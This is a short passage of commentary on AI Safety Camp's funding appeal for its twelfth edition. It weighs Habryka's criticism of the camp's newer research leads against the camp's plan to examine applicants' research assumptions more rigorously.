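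Keeping a team together is valuable only if the programme is still worth running, and experienced organisers can continue a programme after its quality has declined. Habryka thought AI Safety Camp's early record was good but its newer research leads were weaker. The camp now plans to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, according to its appeal for the twelfth edition. That would address part of Habryka's criticism, and it would not have been possible if the camp had closed in 2024.
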